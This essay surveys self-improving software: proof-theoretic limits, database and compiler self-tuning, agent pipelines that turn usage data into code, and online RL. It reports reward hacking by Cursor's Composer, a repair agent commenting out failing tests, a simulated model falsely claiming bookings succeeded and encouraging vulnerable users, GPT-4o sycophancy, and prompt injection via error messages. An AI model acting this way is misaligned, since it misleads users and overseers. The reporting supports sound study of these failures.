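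Löb's theorem, from 1955, stands in the way. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains it in terms of trust. If a proof system can prove "if I can prove this statement, then it is true", it can already prove the statement. In symbols, with $\Box\varphi$ for "$\varphi$ is provable in $T$":

$$T \vdash (\Box\varphi \to \varphi) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad T \vdash \varphi$$

A system that could prove its own reliability about every statement could prove every statement, including false ones. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) applies this result to a chain of agents in which each designs the next. Each agent must prove that its successor's logic is consistent, because an inconsistent logic would let the successor prove that any action achieves the goal. An agent can often prove this for a successor with a weaker logic, but then each generation can prove less than the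 last.

Logicians have found several ways around this obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the successor think but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) weakens the assumptions about knowledge so that an agent doesn't always know whether it knows something, and Löb's theorem no longer follows. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* suggests that a system might be able to trust itself if it weighs arguments and can later change its estimate.

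The obstacle prevents a system from proving that all later generations will reason correctly, but the system can still build a successor and test it. People can't prove that their own reasoning is sound either, and they still train successors.

### Learning without a teacher

A related question is when a person teaching a system can safely leave. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) separates learning a rule from knowing that one has learned it. In its smallest example, adapted here to the hotel, an agent is learning when to ring a guest. It looks at three features of a booking: a foreign number, a group, and a late arrival. It knows that the manager picks some of these features and rings if an odd number of the picked features apply. The manager has picked "foreign" and "group".

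The agent asks about a foreign group (don't ring), a late foreign guest (ring) and a late group (ring). These correct answers fit both the manager's rule and the rule "ring anyone who arrives late". The two rules give different answers for a foreign guest who comes alone and on time. If the agent asks about that guest instead of the late group, only the manager's rule fits, so the manager can leave for good.

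This works because someone guaranteed the form of the rule beforehand. Lu proves that no general procedure can extract such a guarantee from arbitrary program code. Less strict standards can still be useful. In one of Lu's experiments, agents that stopped using the teacher once their predictions stopped changing exceeded a 2% error target in 193 of 600 trials. Checking against fresh examples was safer. When unusual cases were rarer, agents using this check stopped using the teacher in about 91% of trials and never exceeded the target, though some of the resulting programs were still wrong on rare inputs.

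Systems that change how they learn can also lose the ability to learn. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) illustrates this with a learner that keeps making its own formula more complex. The same could happen to hotel software that predicts no-shows from the room price, using 20 past bookings at 20 different prices. A rule with one cut-off might predict that guests with cheap bookings won't show up. Each added cut-off would seem to improve the rule. But with 19 cut-offs, the software can match all 20 bookings whatever the pattern, so the match is no evidence that it can predict whether the next guest will show up.

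Wang and colleagues prove that the standard guarantees of learning still hold when a system modifies itself if and only if there is a bound on the complexity of everything it could turn itself into. They propose accepting a change only if it improves results on separate data by a set margin and keeps complexity under a cap that depends on the amount of data. The theorem assumes that the data keep coming from the same source. Self-building software tends to break that assumption because its changes alter the data it learns from, as when a new booking form changes who books.

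A different problem is that a model trained on its own output can lose rare cases. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) points out that a model that perfectly imitates its own output does not change. But real samples are finite and can miss rare cases. If a model writes one group booking in every 200 and its successor learns from 100 of its bookings, there is a 61% chance that the successor never sees a group booking. It may then never produce one, and neither will any later model that learns only from it. Researchers call this kind of degradation model collapse.

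An outside verifier can prevent model collapse. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output. Without a filter, the digits degraded badly. When a verifier removed poor samples, the final digits looked comparable to those of a model trained on all 60,000 original images.

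Their mathematical analysis, which uses a much simpler model, also shows where this improvement stops. Filtering reduces random error but pulls the model towards the verifier's bias. In the long run the model converges on the centre of the verifier's knowledge, and a stricter verifier changes only how fast this happens. Unless the verifier is unbiased, the early gains level off and may reverse. A model can therefore outperform the data it started with, but it also takes on the verifier's bias.

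### How large the gains might be

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It would design a better machine, which could then do the same, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, quote his conclusion that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make", and add that he gave no mathematical model.

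A simple one shows what the argument needs. Let the first round of self-improvement add 20 points on some scale of ability, and let each later gain be $r$ times the one before. After $n$ rounds the total gain is

$$G_n = 20 \cdot \frac{1 - r^n}{1 - r} \quad (r \neq 1), \qquad G_n = 20n \quad (r = 1)$$

| Each gain compared with the last | After 5 rounds | After 20 rounds | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
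| Half | 39 | just under 40 | 40 |
| 90% | 82 | 176 | 200 |
| Equal | 100 | 400 | none |
| 110% | 122 | 1,145 | none |

The system improves itself in every row, but its progress accelerates only in the last. Good's argument gives a reason to expect further gains, but showing that those gains will grow takes another step. Rounds in the model have no fixed length, so equal gains could still look explosive if each round took half as long as the last. Gains that halve each round would total less than 40 at any speed. The total can also grow without limit while the gains shrink. If each gain is 20 divided by the round number (20, 10, 6.7, 5 and so on), the total eventually passes any figure, but it takes about 1,000 rounds to reach 150.

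What sets $r$ is a race. Suppose each round makes the system $a$ times better at finding improvements, while the remaining improvements become $d$ times harder to find. Then

$$r = \frac{a}{d}$$

If the system gets 30% better and the problem 20% harder each round, gains grow by about 8% a round without limit. If the system instead gets 20% better and the problem 30% harder, the total gain never exceeds 260.

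Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argues that the difficulty of improving models will roughly keep up with their abilities. In his March 2026 Interconnects essay, *Lossy self-improvement*, he accepts that models already help to improve models, but expects progress to look more linear than exponential. One reason is that agents are good at improving a single number, while a leading model has to be good at many things at once, and a lower error on a test doesn't always make a model more useful. Extra agents also add less and less, because similar models tend to try similar ideas, and a researcher who can direct four agents may struggle with 40 and will rarely have 400 worthwhile tasks a day to hand out. People in companies also compete for money and computers, though Lambert thinks this slows progress only slightly.

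A reader of the essay asked whether this friction is permanent or only a current bottleneck. The distinction matters because a bottleneck is an obvious target for the next round of improvement. If assigning tasks slows everything down, agents can learn to assign them. Lambert expects the agents to run into the same difficulty soon, but the essay includes no measurement of how quickly the friction grows.

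His point about single numbers seems harder to answer, and the result on verifiers helps show where it applies. In mathematics, a proof checker reliably checks each new result, so a model can keep learning from its own correct proofs without absorbing a checker's bias. Nobody has an equally reliable way to check whether a website serves its guests or a research direction is worth pursuing. Gains might therefore accelerate in some kinds of work and level off in others.

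Theory shows that a machine can construct a successor more complex than itself and that a program can rewrite all of its own code, but it doesn't give a value for $r$. The impossibility theorems don't cap $r$ either, and Chen and colleagues note that none of them limits what bounded self-improvement can achieve when people direct it. Benchmark scores are a poor guide, since Wang, Piękos and colleagues, in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found a mismatch between coding agents' scores and their potential for further self-improvement. Estimating $r$ requires measuring improvement over several rounds, precisely enough to tell 82 points from 100.

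## Systems that retune themselves within a fixed design

Some software has tuned itself for years within a design that people fixed, without anyone approving each change. It can change how fast a program runs or how much memory it uses, but not what the program is for. Its method of finding improvements stays the same between rounds, so there is no reason to expect the growing gains that Good had in mind. These systems matter to the argument because companies with a lot to lose run them without people making most of the decisions.

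### A web server that chooses its own parts

*Self-Designing Software* (Porter, Faulkner Rainford and Rodrigues-Filho, 2025) describes programs that pick their own design from a pool of small interchangeable parts. Each part offers an interface, a set of functions that other parts can call. Every cache, for example, has a function that stores an item and one that fetches it, whatever rule it uses to discard old items. A program called a meta-composer starts at the part that launches the system, looks up which interfaces that part needs, finds every part that offers them, and does the same for each part it finds. This produces a list of every complete design the pool allows.

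The meta-composer switches designs by replacing the parts that differ while the program keeps running. It loads each new part, copies over any data the old one held, and unloads the old one. It sometimes makes tens of these swaps in less than a second. A badly timed swap can leave the program in a state that neither design could reach alone. For example, if the hotel's server is halfway through sending a compressed page when it swaps in a part that doesn't compress, the guest's browser gets a page that starts compressed and ends as plain text. Testing each design separately would never reveal this fault, so the group wrote its own programming language, Dana, whose rules make such mixtures very hard to produce.

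One of their first examples was a simple web server. It can cache pages, compress them, do both or do neither. Counting the different cache-clearing rules and compression methods, there are 42 possible designs. The objective is speed, which the system measures by timing one function.

No design is best for all traffic. For example, a cache helps when many visitors request the same page but adds overhead without benefit when every request is different. The system has to try designs on live traffic, and each trial of a poor one slows the page for some visitors. Mathematicians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown odds and can find the best one only by spending money on the others. A Bayesian bandit algorithm estimates how good each design is and tracks how uncertain each estimate is. It mostly runs designs with high estimates but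 still tries some whose estimates are very uncertain.

To avoid trying all 42, the system also estimates what each part contributes, using linear regression:

$$\hat{y}(c) = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_j(c)$$

Here $\hat{y}(c)$ is the predicted time for design $c$, $x_j(c)$ is 1 if the design has feature $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $\beta_j$ is the estimated effect of that feature. Suppose the plain server takes 10 milliseconds, the server with a cache takes 6, and the server with compression takes 11. The formula predicts 7 milliseconds for a server with both, before anyone has run it. The prediction could be wrong, perhaps because compressed pages let the cache hold more, but the system can use it to choose which designs to try first.

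Porter and colleagues found that the system quickly settled on a good design, even under noisy, realistic traffic. It also chose different designs for a data-centre server and a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, when both handled the same traffic.

The system did not work out for itself which kinds of traffic to tell apart. The researchers built its classifier largely by hand, which took a good deal of knowledge about web servers. The classifier sorts current requests by how much they would gain from caching and compression, so that the system can recall the right design when similar traffic returns. If a classifier misses a real difference, the measurements vary for no apparent reason, and if it draws too many distinctions, the system has to repeat learning it has already done.

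The number of possible designs is another problem. A program with ten interchangeable slots and four parts for each has $4^{10}$ designs, about a million. Trying each for one second would take 12 days, and users would have to use the bad ones during that time. The researchers suggest modelling likely conditions in advance, or having people remove options that never seem to help. Somebody must also choose the learning algorithm's settings, and each setting builds in a guess about conditions that the system was supposed to discover.

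In an earlier paper, *Losing Control*, Porter and Rodrigues Filho argued for handing the burden of understanding entirely to the software. The 2025 article makes a less sweeping proposal, in which a human "meta-engineer" supplies the pool of parts, chooses the objective, and helps when the automatic search gets stuck.

### Growing new parts from recorded calls

The pool can also gain parts that no programmer wrote. The system briefly records every call to one of its parts, with the inputs and results, then replays the recording offline against altered copies of that part. The copies are produced by genetic improvement, which makes random changes to working source code, combines pieces of the better versions, and repeats this over many generations. The group also inserts new code by picking a line at random and then choosing at random among all the statements that could legally go there. A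 promising version joins the pool, and the live system learns when, if ever, to use it.

So far they have tried this on parts that are hard to break, such as the rule a cache uses to discard items or the hash function that decides where a table stores each entry. A hash function that sends every entry to the same place makes the table very slow, but each lookup still returns the right answer. Random changes therefore tend to leave a working program, and the search only has to compare speeds. A sorting routine is much easier to break, because many changes would leave the list in the wrong order. It's also hard to see what series of small working steps would lead from one sorting method to a quite different one.

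Even with forgiving parts, many changes do nothing alone and help only in combination, so the search can run for a long time without visible progress. The researchers trace each version's family tree to see which changes led to improvements. They suggest keeping both the fastest version and the ancestor with the most productive descendants, because the ancestor's apparently useless code may give a later search a better start.

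This goes beyond choosing among ready-made parts, since the source code is new. But every new part has to fit an interface that people defined. For example, a new rule for discarding cached pages may work better than the old one, but it does the same job.

### Database indexes

Commercial databases do something similar on a far larger scale. An index in a database works like the one in a book. It lets the database go straight to every booking under the name Okafor instead of reading the whole table. But each index takes up space, and the database has to update it whenever a booking changes. Choosing indexes well takes close knowledge of the data and the application, and the work is so laborious that even skilled people rarely revisit their choices.

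Microsoft's cloud service Azure SQL Database can choose and create its own indexes. *Automatically Indexing Millions of Databases in Microsoft Azure SQL Database* (Das, Grbic and colleagues, 2019) reports that the service had been recommending indexes for all its databases for more than two years. It also reports that the service created indexes automatically for a large fraction of those databases and significantly sped up hundreds of thousands of databases.

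To find a promising index, such a tuner uses the database's query optimizer, the component that plans how to answer each query, to estimate how much work a query would take if the index existed. These estimates take little computation but are often wrong. Suppose a hotel chain wants a list of August arrivals with each guest's past stays. The optimizer estimates that there are ten guests, so it plans to use the new index to look up each one separately, at a millisecond each. If there are actually 100,000 guests, the query takes 100 seconds, whereas reading the whole table once might have taken five.

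In *Understanding and Detecting Query Performance Regression in Practical Index Tuning*, Wu, Dutt and colleagues (2025) traced most serious slowdowns to this kind of mistake. When they tuned 724 test queries one at a time, total running time fell from 5.4 hours to 2.9, but 46 of the queries got slower. In one real workload, which they tuned by adding one index at a time, only 20 of 140 steps counted as slowdowns, yet the total running time across the steps rose from 8.7 hours to 13.3. They also cite an earlier figure that Azure had to remove about 11% of its automatically created indexes because they slowed queries down.

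According to Microsoft, the service builds the index at a quiet time and then checks whether the customer's own queries have become faster, rather than relying on the estimate. The check takes between 30 minutes and 72 hours, and is longest for queries that seldom run. The service removes the index immediately if it detects a slowdown at any point, and it also removes an index that brings no significant gain. If an administrator applies the same recommendation by hand, the service neither checks the result nor reverses the change, as *Automatic Index Management in Azure SQL Database* (2018) also warns.

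Even so, Microsoft leaves automatic index creation off unless a customer turns it on. Visual Studio Magazine (2017) reported that automatic tuning would be on by default from January 2018. Microsoft's *New Azure SQL Database automatic tuning default settings* (2020) then announced that index creation and removal would be off by default for new servers and for existing ones without custom settings. The company said only that the new defaults would give optimal performance. They still apply, although a newer Microsoft product, SQL database in Fabric, creates indexes by default. The one option that stayed on in Azure detects when a query has switched to a slower plan and restores the last good plan. It is the most cautious of the three because it only restores a plan that has already worked on that database.

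Oracle tests its indexes before users' queries can touch them. In the system that Chakkappen, Kunjibettu and colleagues, in *Automatic Indexing in Oracle*, describe, a background task wakes about every 15 minutes and works as follows:

1. It lists possible indexes from the columns that recent queries searched on. At this stage each index is only a description and takes up no space.
2. It asks the optimizer which of them it would use, and builds those, but hides them from users' queries.
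3. It reruns the most demanding past queries with the hidden indexes and measures the results.
4. It reveals the indexes that help by more than a set threshold.

If a revealed index later slows one query, Oracle keeps the index and returns that query to its old plan, whereas Microsoft would remove the index for all queries. In one customer's workload, the system improved performance by 15%. Once it has worked through most of the queries, most of its runs do nothing because there is little left to improve.

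Oracle's engineers also had to correct what the system counted as an improvement. An index can speed up searches while slowing down every update to the table, and the system was judging indexes on searches alone. In one case the processor time of an update statement rose from 76 seconds to 155. The engineers added the effect on updates to the test, and the problem went away. The mistake was the same as the one with the hotel's phone number, except that here somebody noticed the missing slowdown and could measure it in the same unit as the benefit.

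Rare events are harder to handle. Azure's optional clean-up removes indexes that have gone unused for 90 days, so it could delete one that the hotel's accountant needs every January. Oracle keeps its record of past queries for 373 days, a period that a person chose so that annual reports would keep their indexes.

### Compilers that learn from live traffic

A compiler translates source code into processor instructions and makes many guesses about which parts of the program will run most. A profile, which records what actually ran, can replace these guesses. Engineers used to get profiles by running a special test version of the program, which was so much trouble that they did it for only a few dozen of Google's largest programs.

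*AutoFDO* (Chen, Li and Moseley, 2016) describes how Google began to take profiles from live machines. A collector samples about a tenth of the machines each day, for ten seconds each. A weekly job turns the samples into profiles, which the compiler uses to build the next release. On ten internal programs, the average gain in speed was 10.5%. Over half of Google's computing time went to programs that used some kind of profile. The slight changes in code between last week's profile and this week's build matter little. For one fast-changing program, a six-month-old profile still gave half the benefit of a fresh one.

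Meta works in much the same way. About 75% of its data-centre computing uses sampled profiles, according to *Revamping Sampling-Based PGO* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2024). Meta's *Strobelight* (2025) reports that some of the company's 200 largest services use up to 20% less processor time as a result.

Google's engineers found that a successful change can wipe out the evidence for itself, a problem that any self-tuning system could have. Programs often decide only at run time which function to call. If a profile shows that the choice is nearly always the same, the compiler can paste that function's code into the place that calls it. The next profile then shows hardly any such calls, so the compiler stops making the change and the program slows down. The calls then reappear in the profile, and the compiler makes the change again. Speed went up and down with every other release until the engineers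 modified the compiler to recognise changes it had made earlier. After that, later rounds tended to beat the first, but the extra benefit faded after a few rounds as the compiler ran out of places to improve, which means that $r$ was below 1 in the simple model of repeated gains.

Teams at Google run their tests on the newly compiled program before releasing it, and by 2016 they had traced only one fault in live use to the compiler. The worst incident in the paper involved correct code that ran too slowly. One service had an error so rare that the profile marked the code for handling it as unimportant, so the compiler optimised that code poorly. When the error occurred, the slow handling set off a cascading overload. The team turned the optimisation off completely because it cared more about steady performance than about a good average.

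### Why nobody has to approve each change

The objective in all these cases is a quantity that a machine can measure soon after the change. The web server's result is available almost immediately, and Azure's within three days. A hotel might have to wait a year to find out whether its new form has damaged its reputation, and by then many other things would have changed too.

A bad change is also easy to undo. An index holds only a copy of data already in the table, so deleting it loses no bookings. Undoing a change doesn't repair the harm it has already done, though. Customers still had hours of slow service before the reversal, and the overload at Google did its damage before anyone could switch the optimisation off. Reversal works best where the harm is mild and builds up slowly enough to measure.

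I think the most important condition is that the program's task stays the same. A query should return the same bookings with or without the index, so the old version shows what a correct answer looks like, and the checker only has to compare speeds. That comparison is no longer enough once a product changes its features in response to its users. Both database companies limit automatic changes to indexes that also enforce a rule, such as that no two bookings may share a reference number. Azure never removes these indexes, since that would change what the database accepts. Oracle never creates them automatically, in case they make a customer's legitimate entries fail.

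People drew that boundary and many others beforehand. For Azure, they decided:

- whether the service may create or remove indexes at all
- that no new index may fill the database beyond 90% of its maximum size
- that tables above 10 gigabytes get no recommendations
- that work on an index starts only when the database is quiet
- how large a gain has to be for the index to stay.

At Google, people chose which programs to profile and wrote rules for rejecting poor profiles. An operator looks at a rejected profile before relaxing the rules for it.

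An example from Meta shows the limits of a fixed design. An engineer looking through live profiles noticed that a large advertising service spent a lot of time copying a list. The compiler had the profiles too, but it could not remove the copy because it has to preserve what the source code specifies. The engineer read the code, decided that the copy was unintentional, and added a single ampersand, which made the program use the original list. Meta estimates that this saved the capacity of 15,000 servers a year.

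## Products that turn usage data into new code or retrained models

Several companies now sell software that reads usage data, works out what is wrong and edits the source code, which Meta left to an engineer. Other companies retrain a language model on its users' reactions. Both approaches can change what a program does, not just how fast it runs.

### How PostHog turns a complaint into a pull request

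PostHog sells tools that record how people use websites and apps. Its *What if your product built itself?* describes a pipeline that turns those records into code, and *Anatomy of a pull request*, also from PostHog, follows a composite example through the pipeline. In the example, a new release of an online shop breaks the checkout for anyone with a discounted item in the cart. The error log records the failure, session recordings show customers repeatedly clicking "Confirm order", and two customers write to support.

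The pipeline first collects these records, which PostHog calls signals. Some come from sources open to the public, so an attacker could cause an error whose message contains instructions for the agent to publish company data. A language model screens every signal and drops those that look malicious. The pipeline then converts the rest to one format and weights each by importance.

The pipeline then has to group the error, the clicking and the complaints as one problem. PostHog first tried turning each signal into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to place similar texts close together, and grouping signals whose embeddings were close. This worked badly because an error log looks more like another error log than like a customer's message about the same fault. Now a language model writes a few short queries about what each signal concerns, and the pipeline matches those instead. When the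 combined weight of a group's signals passes a threshold, an agent starts investigating.

The agent reads the shop's code and fetches related logs. In the example, it finds that the discount function returns nothing for coupons in an old format. It writes a summary, sets a priority and uses the code's history to suggest a reviewer.

The pipeline then judges whether it can act. If there is too little evidence, it holds the report until more arrives. If the fix depends on a product decision, such as how to treat old coupons, it sends the report to a person. Otherwise an agent writes the fix, adds a test that reproduces the fault, opens a pull request and keeps revising it until the automatic tests pass. PostHog added the judging step because an agent given only "onboarding is broken" will change something whether or not the change makes sense. Errors usually pass this step easily, but session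 recordings and chat messages tend to reveal vaguer problems with many possible solutions.

According to PostHog's *The self-improving loop*, the software checks after a release whether its target metric moved, and the result becomes a new signal. PostHog also runs loops like this on itself. Its September 2026 list of them includes "scouts", agents that explore product data on a schedule and fix their own instructions. That would be recursive if the scouts' findings improved as a result.

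### Amplitude's Wave

An agent can easily fix an error because it is specific, but the error may not matter much. Amplitude, another analytics company, raises this objection in its June 2026 account of its product Wave, which is meant to identify what is worth building. A team describes part of its product in a few sentences, and agents search usage statistics, recordings, complaints and competitors' products for weak spots. Other agents write up each problem with its evidence. A language model assesses the write-ups, and a classifier uses the assessments to predict whether a person would give each one a thumbs-up. Wave drops or demotes the unpromising ones and writes specifications for the rest.

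In one case, Wave found that clicking "stop" during an AI agent's reply deleted the user's whole session. Recordings showed people losing their conversations. At least seven users had complained, and users abandoned about 30% of the affected sessions within a minute. A coding agent wrote the fix, two other agents reviewed it, and Amplitude's lead engineer approved and merged it.

Amplitude reports that its staff liked about 5% of the first version's suggestions and now like more than 70%. Part of the rise could come from the classifier, which hides suggestions that people would probably dislike. Staff say they would act on about half of the suggestions, but only about 11% are released as changes. Amplitude also describes this share as "low single digits", which is inconsistent with 11%. A common reason for rejecting a suggestion is that the feature already exists. Amplitude also attributes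 the low release rate to the heavy review that mature code needs, and acknowledges that deciding what is worth building remains a matter of taste.

New code is easier. An Amplitude engineer ran the loop on a new, low-stakes app and left it alone for a week, and it shipped 101 features. One simulated avalanches, and another, which the agent chose after researching competitors, predicted where to find mushrooms. A screen recording showed each feature working, but Amplitude doesn't report whether anyone used them. The experiment is good evidence that agents can keep adding working features without help, but little evidence that they can learn from usage which features to add.

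### Where a person still approves

PostHog describes its system as working without instructions, but it leaves pull requests off by default. A customer who turns them on sets a priority threshold. A person then reviews and merges each one, so nothing reaches production automatically, according to the company's documentation.

LogRocket, Sentry and Amplitude all let customers decide how much their software does without a person. LogRocket's *The era of self-improving software is here* (2026) announces that the company's software will choose which problems to fix and send them to coding agents, without engineers having to delegate. Customers set the criteria for sending problems and review the pull requests. Sentry's *Build an automated debugging workflow with Seer* describes how customers can have the agent stop after the diagnosis, after the plan, or after it has opened a pull request. On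 several of its own projects, Sentry lets the agent go as far as the pull request. Amplitude lets customers adjust how much Wave does alone, but on Amplitude's own code even simple fixes need a person's approval.

In the LightCMS case, the owner had to start every piece of work. These products start work automatically, a step the argument for people dropping out left unexplained. They still need human approval, which should disappear if that argument is right, and it may not last. In the talk *Self Driving Products*, PostHog engineer Snyder (2026) hopes to let an agent approve easy changes and release them behind a feature flag, a switch that can turn a new feature off again. PostHog already has an agent called StampHog that approves 20% of all the company's pull requests, for about $300 a month, and passes uncertain cases to people.

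That figure comes from PostHog's *10,000 PRs a month is easy*, which also shows that little of the company's code starts with usage data. Agents open about 70% of the pull requests for its main code, but the self-driving pipeline accounts for only about 4% of pull requests, so roughly one agent pull request in seventeen began with a signal from the product. Presumably an employee told an agent what to do in most of the others.

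PostHog argues that quality has held up, citing only 9 reversals among 4,868 merged changes in June 2026. This count is a weak measure because it includes only changes with "revert" in the title, and because PostHog prefers to repair faults quickly. Changes labelled as fixes rose from 309 a month to 1,997 in about a year. But total changes grew just as fast, and the main services stayed up more than 99.9% of the time, so PostHog's conclusion is plausible.

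### How many changes people accept

I found no independent measurement of how often customers accept changes from these pipelines. The nearest evidence comes from agents that repair code for other reasons. Meta's *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* and Google's *Catching Developers in the Flow* describe agents that repair failed tests at each company. An outside study cited in *VeeReview* (2026) counted how often public GitHub projects rejected agents' fixes.

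| Source | What people accepted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PostHog, on its customer Juno | pull requests from the pipeline | about 90% |
| Amplitude, on its own code | Wave's suggestions, as released changes | about 11% |
| *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) | repairs for failed tests at Meta | 25.5% |
| *Catching Developers in the Flow* (2026) | suggested repairs for failed tests at Google | 9.7% |
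| *VeeReview*, citing the GitHub study | agents' fixes in public projects | 53.6% |

Only the last row comes from people with no stake in the agent, and Juno is a customer that PostHog chose to advertise. The rows also measure different things. Google's agent had made 295,508 suggestions to developers who were busy with their own work and could ignore them without consequence. Three expert developers reviewed a sample of its repairs and judged 67% accurate. Some developers had probably moved on before the suggestion arrived, since Google names speed as a remaining problem. Another problem is that the agent sometimes "repairs" a failing test by commenting it out.

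The rejection of an agent's pull request doesn't show that the code was bad. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* found clear failures by the agent in only 35.7% of the rejections it examined, and no visible reason in 33.1%. Reviewers do seem less likely to approve agents' work. *Merged, Not Measured* found that, when the same maintainers reviewed performance fixes by agents and humans, a third party approved 35% of the agents' fixes and 53% of the humans'. Nearly all the approved fixes in both groups were merged. Most of these pull requests probably began with a developer's instruction, so they show how well agents write fixes but not how well usage data identifies what to fix.

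### A to-do list that repaired itself

The programmer Jeff Johnston left out the approval. In *Towards self-improving software*, he describes a small to-do list web app in which he planted three bugs, so that ticking off, editing or deleting a task would crash the app.

When the app crashed, it saved the error details and a prompt to fix only that bug, run the tests and save the change. It then shut down, and a short script started Claude Code with its permission checks switched off. After the repair, the script restarted the app, and the user saw a friendly note about the fix. The first crash happened because the code queried a database column as "is_completed" when its name was "completed", and Claude Code corrected the name. Nobody approved the changes, although Johnston notes that the same script could open a pull request instead.

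Closing this loop took fewer than a hundred lines of ordinary code, which suggests that commercial products require approvals by choice. But Johnston picked faults that raised errors. The hotel's form never crashed when it rejected foreign phone numbers, so an error handler would not have caught the problem. The setup also lacks PostHog's screen for hostile messages, so an attacker who got instructions into an error could reach an agent with no permission checks. This risk hardly matters for a to-do list on one person's computer.

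### Cursor's models and their users

Retraining a model on its users' behaviour changes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and nobody can review that change by reading it. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, retrains a model this way several times a day.

It began with Tab, a model that suggests the programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method, reinforcement learning, which makes actions that earned a high reward more likely. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer will accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

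$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore does best by making no suggestion when the chance of acceptance is below 25%. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the total number accepted was about the same as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$). Fewer interruptions are worth having, but a reader who saw only the acceptance rate might think the model had become much more helpful.

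Cursor then applied the method to Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the company can release a new version every five hours. It converts users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, tests the new version, and deploys it if no result is much worse. Speed matters because the method works best when the data come from the model being trained, and each update makes the old data less relevant. Cursor reports that in live comparisons, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and responses came 10.3% faster.

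Composer also found ways to exploit the reward. It works by issuing commands, such as one to read a file. Cursor originally threw away examples with invalid commands, so they earned neither reward nor penalty. Composer learned to issue a broken command on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task. Tab learned to stay silent for the same reason, to avoid a penalty, but Cursor had given Tab that option deliberately and gave Composer this one by accident. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken commands as failures.

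In the second exploit, Composer learned to ask for clarification instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. This was harder to spot because asking a question is often right. Composer's editing rate began to fall steeply, which people at Cursor noticed in their monitoring, and they changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live users are harder to cheat than a simulation, because they are trying to get something done, and that each exploit works like a bug report. They correctly note that a higher reward means a better model by definition if the reward captures what users want, but both exploits occurred because it didn't. The argument is strongest for programming, where users often find out within the hour whether an edit works, and weaker where a bad answer feels good at first.

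### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI says the ratings can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift towards flattery.

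Before the release, the new model did well in OpenAI's automatic tests, and the small number of users who tried it in a live trial seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because the test and trial results were good.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. Azure removes a bad index automatically, but an automatic check here would most likely have measured users' ratings, which had looked fine in the trial.

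People designed the reward, tested the model, and approved the release, so this system did not run without them. But the approvers gave more weight to the same kind of signal that had helped cause the fault. OpenAI has since promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when live comparisons look good. Fortune (2025) reported that experts see no easy fix for sycophancy and think fixing it would take more substantial changes to how companies train models.

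### When training for approval goes wrong

Five months earlier, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had reported much worse behaviour in simulation. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the model on the good and bad ratings, collected new conversations, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

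In one of their four settings, a user asks the model to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk people out of the trip, for instance by questioning the weather at their destination. A real traveller who was told the booking had succeeded would discover at the airport that it hadn't, long after giving the model a good rating.

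In another setting, users talked about problems such as drug use, and the researchers made only 2% of them gullible and likely to reward encouragement. The trained model encouraged those users' harmful behaviour and gave the others appropriate advice. A company that looked only at average ratings could easily miss this, because among 10,000 users, 9,800 would get the same good advice as before and 200 would give higher ratings, raising the average.

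The remedies helped less than the researchers expected. Mixing in safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data. When a second model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking model stopped lying but learned to steer people away from booking. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change. The results show that a small, vulnerable group of users can be enough to cause harmful behavior. They don't show how often this happens in practice, because Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected trouble and did not test real users.

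Meta has tested a milder version on real people. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a chatbot partly to attract "Love" reactions, the hearts that users can attach to a reply. They gave this objective a low weight in one version and a higher weight in another, alongside fixed weights for helpfulness and safety. Live users then compared them with a version that ignored hearts:

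| Version | Hearts | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weight on hearts | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| Low weight | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Higher weight | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

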